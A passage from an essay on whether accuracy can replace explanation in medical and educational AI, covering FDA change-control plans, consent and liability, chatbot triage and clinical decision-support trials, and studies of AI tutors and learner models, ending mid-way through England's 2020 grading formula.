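Ploug and Holm reply that a patient can still learn how well such a program performed when the clinic introduced it and in its most recent test. These results are useful, but they may not apply to the version used to examine him.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with planned updates through what it calls predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer can submit such a plan when it applies to market a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts:

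- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current version (2025) keeps this approach. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and to know whether each will be made automatically or manually. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, about a similar draft for devices in general, adds that changes must be consistent with the manufacturer's quality management system.

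For example, the maker of the skin program could plan to retrain it on photographs from new cameras and promise to release the new version only if it missed no more melanomas than before in any group of patients. The plan wouldn't let the company start using the program to diagnose rashes. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can propose other approaches.

These plans seem a reasonable compromise. Without them, a company might leave a known fault unfixed to avoid another application, and with no review it could replace a well-tested program with a worse one. But a plan can cover only changes that someone has thought of, so it may not include the repair if nobody expected the program to react to ink. The plan also doesn't give the man a right to have the program changed.

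Language models are harder to fit into such a plan. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and that comments are due by 19 October. Many of these devices rely on another company's model. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this company may update the model after the device is on sale. The device's maker could then have a different product without changing anything itself. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that changes to a device's prompts, safeguards or sources of information can also alter its behaviour.

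Mondaq also reports that the FDA is considering how to assess risk over whole conversations, which makes sense given how much worse models did by the fifth message in Joy and Farhan's experiment. The FDA is asking, too, whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could reveal faults that no test had anticipated, but only after some patients had encountered them. Someone would also have to notice the faults, and a patient whose chatbot has wrongly agreed with him has no obvious reason to complain.

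## Healthcare: what patients and clinicians are owed

Doctors must get patients' informed consent, involve them in decisions, meet the accepted standard of care and be able to justify their own judgement. An accurate program can help doctors meet the standard of care, but it helps much less with the other three duties.

### Consent and shared decisions

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was about to give birth in Scotland. Diabetic mothers often have large babies, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her son's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, partly because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely. His shoulders got stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think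 significant, and about reasonable alternatives.

The obstetrician may have been right about the odds, but she didn't tell her patient what they were. A program with perfect estimates could leave a patient just as badly informed, so accuracy can't replace consent. The woman whose scan a program flagged for pancreatic cancer can consent without an explanation of its calculations, but she needs to know how often it is wrong about patients like her, what the operation might do to her, and whether she could safely wait for another test.

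*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* compares opaque programs with diagnoses of diseases that have no known cause and diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment for scarred lungs even when nobody knows what scarred them. This is a good reply to the view that consent requires a full causal explanation. But a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases ruled out and the tests used. The woman's doctor can offer only the program's track record, and should tell her so.

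*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, which draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, argues that patients should do more than consent. It describes them as "fellow workers" who should help doctors interpret a program's output. Suppose a program rates a man's risk of a heart attack as high partly because his record lists him as a smoker. If his doctor shows him the data the program used, he can tell her that he quit ten years ago. This works better as an offer than as a requirement, because some patients are too ill to take part and others would rather leave the interpretation to the doctor. A more accurate program is no substitute for the offer, because it may still lack facts that the patient would have supplied.

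### The standard of care and liability

In English law, a doctor generally isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, courts have been able to reject such a practice if it has no logical basis. American states have their own rules, but their courts also tend to ask what a competent doctor would have done. An AI program's accuracy matters because competent doctors use good tests, but the court is judging the doctor's conduct, and the program's accuracy alone may not be enough to defend it.

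The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that liability law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient does badly, following accepted practice will probably protect her from liability, even if the program was right. If she gives the higher dose and it harms the patient, she may be liable, even if the program is right more often than accepted practice. This would change if following the program became accepted practice, since a doctor who ignored it might then be negligent.

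A patient may also be able to sue the hospital, as the doctor's employer or for choosing the program carelessly. Suing the developer is harder because the patient usually has to show that the product was defective, and one wrong answer from a program with a known error rate may not be enough. An EU directive that member states must apply from December 2026 treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

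It is less clear whether an unexplained output undermines a doctor's ability to justify her judgement. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that it need not, since doctors also follow clinical guidelines without repeating the research behind them. A critic quoted in the review objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows when to hold back, for example when the trials included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. The review answers that she can compare her patient with the people in a program's training data in the same way. That is a good answer if the developer publishes a description of those people, but the description wouldn't warn her that the program reacts to purple ink.

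Clinicians disagree about this too. *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive-care professionals in 24 countries. One nurse said that if she always had to explain her decisions, the computer probably should too. One doctor thought everybody would be happy with an opaque program as long as it worked. Most interviewees weren't using AI, and the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, so the study is better evidence of what clinicians expected than of what they need in practice.

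### Who gets the liver

The demand for explanation is strongest when a hospital has to refuse someone treatment so that another patient can have it. Most countries have given donated livers first to the patients most likely to die soon without one. They have estimated this with a score called MELD, which in its original form was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

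Bilirubin, like creatinine, is a waste product in the blood, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. If a patient's creatinine doubles and nothing else changes, her score rises by 9.57 × ln 2, or about 6.6 points. A doctor can therefore tell a patient exactly why someone else is ahead of her.

People can also find faults in a formula like this. Women tend to have less creatinine than men whose kidneys work equally well, so the score made some women seem less ill than they were. Researchers could have discovered from transplant records alone that women were at a disadvantage, but knowing the formula made it much easier to see why. The American transplant system now uses a version that adds points for women.

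MELD leaves out facts about the donor, so doctors can't use it to tell which patient a particular liver would suit best. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes a British system that uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient. It is harder to follow than MELD, but doctors can still work out how much each fact counts. Neural networks may match livers to patients more accurately, but nobody can say how much weight they give each fact.

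Rueda and colleagues argue that a fair allocation needs a fair procedure as well as good results. A hospital that refuses a patient a liver should be able to show that it didn't count her address or job against her. Leaving her address and job out of the data isn't enough, because a combination of medical facts may stand in for them. If nobody can tell how a neural network weighed the evidence, the hospital can't fully show that it treated her fairly, and she has little basis for an appeal.

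London would reply that patients accept many treatments nobody can explain, and that a less accurate system wastes livers and lets more patients die. The second point is serious, but the first doesn't apply well to liver allocation. A patient who takes lithium hopes to benefit from the drug nobody can explain, while one whom a network ranks too low for a liver may die so that someone else can benefit.

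The public may nevertheless agree with London. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and colleagues, who found that people tend to choose accuracy over explanation when the two conflict in allocating scarce treatments. Most members of citizens' juries made the same choice about kidney transplants, although they valued explanation more than accuracy in criminal justice. People who don't know whether they will ever need a kidney have good reason to prefer the system that saves the most lives. But a patient who has just lost her place may still want to know why, and it would be hard to justify denying her an explanation on the grounds that a jury preferred accuracy.

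*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* answers a related objection from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks opaque AI can't meet the standard of public reason. Public reason is John Rawls's idea that governments must justify their use of power with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. The paper replies that a public body can justify allowing a program by testing it rigorously, even without knowing how it works. But it defends this only for "at least lower risk" programs, and refusing someone a liver is among the riskiest medical decisions.

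A hospital could use a network only to estimate how long a liver would last in each patient, and apply a published rule to the estimates. The hospital could then defend the rule, though it still couldn't tell a patient why her estimate was low. That seems acceptable if the network saves many more lives than an explainable system would, but not if it saves only a few more.

### Accurate chatbots and misinformed patients

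Many patients now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

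When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. People without a model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

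Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answers. Users had no easy way to choose among the suggested conditions, since only 34 per cent were correct. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

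Standard tests didn't predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them, and simulated patients got better results than real people. Nature Asia (2026) reports the study's conclusion that current models aren't ready for direct patient care. The participants weren't ill, and all three models are old by late 2026. A newer model that asked better questions might do much better, but that would support the main point that patients need help working out what to tell the chatbot. Part of a doctor's job is to ask about the symptoms that matter, rather than expect the patient to know which ones do.

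The other important study of 2026 found a more basic problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the service for health questions that OpenAI launched in January. The study used 60 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions, which produced 960 replies. Three doctors independently decided how urgently each patient needed care, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

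The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but showed crisis messages inconsistently to people with suicidal thoughts. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that when a scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times higher. At those odds, a 5 per cent chance would rise to about 38 per cent. The study found no significant effect of race or gender.

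This test involved no confused user, so defenders of accuracy can fairly say the service just wasn't accurate enough. The 52 per cent figure depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, and it doesn't estimate how often real users get bad advice. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, found that a product for doctors tended to err on the side of caution. That is better for someone with ketoacidosis, although too much caution would fill emergency departments with people who don't need them. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks the real test will be how these products perform with actual patients, where human clinicians still do better.

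### A program that checks the clinician

A program can also advise someone who already has a duty to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed the problem on any other day and sent the child home, and she credited a program that checks her work. A specialist confirmed that the child had a heart defect.

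Clinical officers have less training than doctors and provide most primary care in Kenya. Njeri's employer, Penda Health, built the program, AI Consult, using GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they continue, but they can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to the AI program. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits). In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared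 with 4.3 per cent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI paid for this study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records. The raters saw only what clinicians had written down, so a program that prompted them to write fuller notes could have made their care look better than it was.

In the first month, the program had little effect on how clinicians handled red alerts. Penda then coached them and showed each one how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. This worked, but the comparison counted sensible refusals the same as careless ones. If managers want clinicians to rely on the alerts appropriately, they should also find out how often clinicians were right to ignore one.

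Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers didn't. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the program, but the plausible range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, included no effect.

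The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most patients got better whatever their officer did. Officers with the program recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, as in the earlier study, but better records haven't yet led to a clear improvement in patients' health.

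A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 per cent and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4 per cent. Officers would usually have done better to follow the alerts, but obeying every one would have given some patients bad advice. Penda could ask officers to write a one-line reason whenever they override a red alert, which would make careless refusals harder without punishing good ones.

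The two studies also handled consent differently. In the trial, research staff told patients that an AI tool would be used to help clinicians. In the earlier study, an ethics committee decided that Penda's general consent form was enough. Ploug and Holm think clinics must always tell patients about AI advice, so they would prefer the trial's approach. That approach added little burden, and patients in both groups were equally satisfied with their care.

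### Advice that a clinician can review

American law gives companies a reason to explain their programs to clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before hospitals use it. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
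- It gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets those professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. To meet the last condition, a company should describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in studies. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because clinicians may not have time to review this information. Under the revised guidance, the FDA is more lenient toward software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

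The program that flagged the woman's scan would fail the first condition, however well it explained its results. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so ChatGPT Health couldn't use it for advice to patients. A program like AI Consult comes closer to qualifying because its alerts include a reason, which an officer can check against her notes and the national guidelines. But the reason a language model gives may not be the actual basis for its recommendation, so she may not be reviewing that basis.

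The Act lets a company skip the FDA's review if clinicians can check the program's reasoning, even though that reasoning may be wrong. This nearly reverses London's position that testing matters more than explanation. The exemption is sensible if clinicians do check the reasoning, but the law requires only that the software be intended to let them, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study checked less when their system was better. It would be safer to exempt a program only if a trial had also shown that clinicians catch its mistakes.

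### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a company called Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's AI office can relax some state rules for companies testing new products, though it can't waive federal law. Under the terms announced at launch, the system could renew about 190 common drugs but couldn't start a patient on a new one. The terms excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could handle that class alone. It was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

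There is a good case for trying this. A man who can't get an appointment may run out of his blood pressure tablets, so this should be compared with the care he would otherwise get, which may be none. Renewing a drug he already takes safely is also much easier than diagnosing him.

The evidence at the launch was weaker than it sounded. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. But agreeing with doctors isn't the same as being right, and urgent care isn't prescription renewal. The 250 reviews don't rule out rare mistakes either. If the system made a serious mistake in 1.2 per cent of renewals, the chance of its getting through 250 without one would be

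(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. A perfect score would therefore be reassuring, but it wouldn't exclude a dozen serious mistakes in every 1,000 renewals. The review could detect even fewer problems if it only checked the information that the patient had supplied. As Bean and colleagues found, people often leave out something important, so the system should ask directly about side effects, pregnancy and new medicines.

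Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system and said the system would have the same level of responsibility as a doctor. In practice, an insurer may pay an injured patient, which is better than leaving him to work out whom to sue. But he can't learn from an insurance payment why the system renewed a drug that was damaging his kidneys.

If Utah required a written rule for each drug, somebody could tell him. For example, the rule for a blood pressure tablet that can affect the kidneys might allow a renewal only if the patient had had a normal blood test in the past year. A named doctor at the company would have to defend the rule, and the patient could find out whether the system had followed it. If he hadn't had the test, the system would have to pass him to a doctor, even if it rated him very likely to be well.

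## Education: what learners and teachers are owed

A patient who gets the right medicine usually has what he came for, even if he could never have chosen it himself. A student who copies the solution to a quadratic equation also has a correct answer, but his teacher wanted him to be able to solve the next one alone. Philosophers of education describe what he missed in different ways, but most think teachers owe students more than true statements.

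### Teaching and the demand for reasons

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argued in *The Language of Education* (1960) that teaching is more than getting someone to believe something, since lies and threats can do that too. A teacher must, at least at some points, submit to the pupil's independent judgement and "his demand for reasons". If a pupil asks why he may add the same number to both sides of an equation, "because the book says so" isn't a good enough answer.

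Harvey Siegel, a philosopher at the University of Miami, builds on Scheffler. In *Rational Thinking and Intellectually Virtuous Thinking*, Siegel (2023) describes a critical thinker as someone who is "appropriately moved by reasons". He thinks schools should help pupils think this way, mainly because pupils are persons, and a school that made them believe things without letting them ask why would fail to respect them. In *Critical Thinking, Autonomy and Practical Reason*, Cuypers (2004) finds a tension in this argument, because Kant's principle of respect for persons rests on a strong view of reason's power to guide and motivate us. But Siegel also argues that children will need to run their own lives and take part in a democracy, and those arguments depend less heavily on Kant.

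Rucker (2020) likewise says that teaching draws students into giving and asking for reasons, the practice that Brandom thinks every assertion belongs to. If this is right, explaining is a large part of a tutor's job, not an addition that makes a correct answer more acceptable.

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks the goal is understanding, by which she means a grasp of a whole subject that fits the facts, responds to evidence and lets someone draw further conclusions. A person can partly understand a subject while believing false things about it. In her example, a young child thinks humans descended from apes, when strictly speaking humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape. The child still understands more about evolution than a classmate who thinks people have always existed, but a program that marked only for truth would mark them both wrong.

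Duncan Pritchard, a British philosopher, shows that someone can have a true belief from a reliable source and still not understand. In his example, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows why it burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks education should develop intellectual character, including curiosity and care with evidence. He accepts that a device can become part of how someone thinks, so he needn't object to a pupil using a calculator she has mastered. But a pupil who pastes an equation into a chatbot does little to direct the work.

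### Facts that a teacher should just tell

Alvin Goldman, the main developer of reliabilism, disagreed with much of this. He argued that education, like science, aims at true belief, and that critical thinking is valuable as a means to it. Children learn most of what they know because somebody told them, and they usually can't check it.

His view is right for many facts. If a girl writing a letter in French asks for the word for "bridge", her tutor should tell her that it's *pont*. Asking her to guess would waste her time, because she can't work it out. Scheffler's definition allows for this, since it requires teachers to submit to a pupil's demand for reasons only at some points.

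Showing students solutions can also help them learn. In experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, beginners who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than those who had practised by solving problems. The benefit didn't extend to problems with a different structure. So a tutor can reasonably show a beginner a solution with its steps, provided the beginner then tries a problem without it.

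Whether an answer comes too soon depends on what the exercise is for. If the teacher set it so that pupils would practise a method, a tutor that supplies the result removes the practice. But if a pupil needs the result to practise something else, the tutor should give it to her.

### Practising with a chatbot

The best-known evidence comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the trial, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

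The researchers assigned whole classes to different ways of practising. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions that contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The instructions told it to give hints without giving away the answer. These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

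| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well in the exam as students who had used only books. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both groups had learned.

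The students misjudged the tools' effects too. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than other students, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain its users' poor exam results. Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT Base was more likely to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did much worse on that problem but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. The users' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that students were mainly using the program as a crutch.

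That is probably right, but the trial doesn't prove that a perfectly accurate chatbot would do the same harm. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it could be due to chance. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and gave students hints instead of answers, while GPT Base did neither, so the trial doesn't show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from the hints.

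*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for a similar effect outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign students to use a chatbot, so other changes in how they worked may explain part of the result.

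### A trial in which the chatbot helped

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They let only some of the students use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

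Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those who could not, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which averaged 50 per cent, and they also wrote better essays when working without AI. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

Most students who used AI worked with it, usually by asking it to explain something. About 9 per cent had it do the work for them. Their essays were better than the control group's on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later. If half the students were in the AI group, that 9 per cent was only about seven people. They had also chosen to use AI that way, so they might have learned less than other students even without it.

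This trial and the Turkish one are compatible. An undergraduate who asks what a blockchain is needs information she doesn't have, like the girl who needs a French word. The Turkish students already had the information in their notes and needed practice using it. Contractor and Reyes also kept the students in the room, so none of them could use the chatbot to finish early and do something else, as a student might at home.

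### Tutors who supervise an AI tutor

Having a person check a chatbot's messages is one way to keep it from handing over answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Google and Eedi, a company that runs a maths platform, tested LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform gave them a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor could edit or replace each one.

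After a chat with a human tutor, 91.2 per cent of pupils got the same question right on their second try, compared with 93 per cent after a chat with LearnLM supervised by a tutor and 65.4 per cent after a prewritten hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test because pupils answered it without help. They got it right 66.2 per cent of the time after supervised LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The true difference between supervised LearnLM and the human tutors on that question could plausibly be anything from 1.4 points in the tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's.

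The tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. They changed about a quarter of its messages, mostly for other reasons. These results are encouraging, but both companies were testing their own products, and the trial can't show how LearnLM would have done alone.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) concludes from such research that, without human oversight, even models tuned for teaching may not consistently work out what instruction a student needs. It also describes an earlier American trial by Wang and colleagues, in which a program suggested replies to human tutors. Those tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than students whose tutors didn't have it, and students of lower-rated tutors gained the most.

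*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of AI help, this time without a tutor reading each message. The trial randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to practise maths on a platform with or without AI. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains were among students who had AI and also had to show mastery of a skill before moving on, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised. It is a good sign when AI helps a pupil correct a mistake, but schools shouldn't assume that she will remember the correction a week later.

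### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

A pupil who asks for an answer and gets a question instead might object that the tutor is overriding her wishes for her own good. If respect for her as a person is the reason to care about her judgement, it seems odd to ignore her judgement about what help she wants.

The objection has less force when the pupil shares the aim of the exercise. Someone who asks a friend to test her on French verbs doesn't want the friend to give her the answers, even if she asks for one halfway through. Pupils are also often wrong about what helps them, as the Turkish students were. They can still ask for a different kind of help, and practice they skip may be hard to make up before an exam.

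But withholding can go too far. In the British trial, 44.3 per cent of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM's questions were exasperating the pupil. One tutor said LearnLM would ask a child who had already solved the problem to dig deeper, and the child would reply, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A child who says this may be wrong, but the tutor can check by giving her a new problem and letting her leave if she solves it.

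A tutor can also explain why it is holding back. It might tell the boy that he will have to solve such equations alone on Friday, offer him a hint, and show him a worked solution if he is still stuck after two serious attempts. This treats him as someone who can assess reasons, as Scheffler and Siegel want. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, used a program that was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. The study suggests that this kind of design can help students manage their own learning, and that the design may matter more than the model.

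An adult who uses a chatbot to fill in a tax form has much more reason than a pupil to complain if it gives her a lesson instead, because she wants a completed form and hasn't enrolled in a course. A general-purpose chatbot often can't distinguish her from a pupil with homework, which is one reason for schools to choose a program whose purpose is clear.

### Working out what a learner knows

To decide whether to give a hint, an answer or a harder problem, a tutor needs some idea of what the pupil already knows. Tutoring programs have long kept a learner model, which is a running estimate of this. In the 1990s, Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Let K be the probability that a pupil knows a skill, s the chance that she slips and gets a question wrong although she knows how to do it, and g the chance that she gets it right without knowing.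 After a right answer, the new estimate is

K(1 − s) / [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g].

If K is 0.5, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A wrong answer lowers it to about 0.11. The program then raises the estimate slightly to allow for what she learned from the question.

Now suppose she has a chatbot open in another window, so she could get the right answer 90 per cent of the time without knowing the skill. With g at 0.9, a right answer leaves the estimate at 0.45/0.90, or 0.5, so it carries no information about whether she knows the skill. A program that didn't account for the chatbot would still raise its estimate to 0.82 and move her on to something harder. To adjust to a learner, a tutor needs some work that she did without help.

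Newer learner models replace the formula with a small neural network trained on many pupils' records. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used records from an American maths platform to test how well one of these networks and Llama 3 8B, a small language model, could predict whether a pupil would get the next question right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones scores 1, the dedicated model scored 0.83 and the language model 0.69. Nearly 200 hours of further training on pupils' records raised the language model's score to 0.77, while the dedicated model took less than a minute to train.

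Without that training, the language model predicted only 20 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 64 per cent for the dedicated model. It would therefore have missed most of the times a pupil was about to need help. It also moved its estimate of a skill in the wrong direction about half the time, for example by lowering it after a correct answer. The dedicated model did this 41 per cent of the time, which is still poor.

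Other comparisons have found similar results. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), who work for Eedi and a partner institute, found in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* that dedicated models predicted about 72 to 73 per cent of responses correctly. The best language model without special training predicted 66.5 per cent correctly, no better than a rule based only on how often pupils in general got each question right. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested larger open models on another set of records. Their predictions were right 52 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for always predicting a correct answer. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

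Hooshyar and colleagues also gave the language model only a list of skills, question numbers and results. This was a fair test of tracking, but it didn't use what language models do best. Suppose two pupils both fail to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One factorises it correctly as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 but then writes x = −2 or −3. The other divides everything by x and gets stuck. A model that records only right and wrong treats them alike, but one that can read their working might detect that the first needs a reminder about signs and the second needs to learn to factorise.

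A model that can read a pupil's working may still not use it well. Hooshyar and colleagues describe a study by Borchers and Shou in which three language models wrote replies to pupils in 75 tutoring situations. The researchers then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the last hint. The replies changed noticeably only when the pupil's wrong steps were missing. It therefore seems sensible to follow Hooshyar and colleagues' suggestion that a dedicated model track what a pupil knows and a language model write the explanations. The teacher should be able to see both the record and the explanations, and to correct the record when she knows that the pupil was ill or had help from a brother.

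### England's grades in 2020

A grading system can get the overall results about right and still treat individual pupils unfairly, as England's experience in 2020 shows. Accuracy does seem to matter more in grading than in tutoring, because universities and employers use grades to judge what a pupil can do.

When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers instead sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a formula to work out how many of each grade a school should get:

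share of pupils with a grade = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years. Ofqual used pupils' earlier exam results to predict the share who would get it. This prediction is q for this year's pupils and p for the past pupils. The proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record is r.

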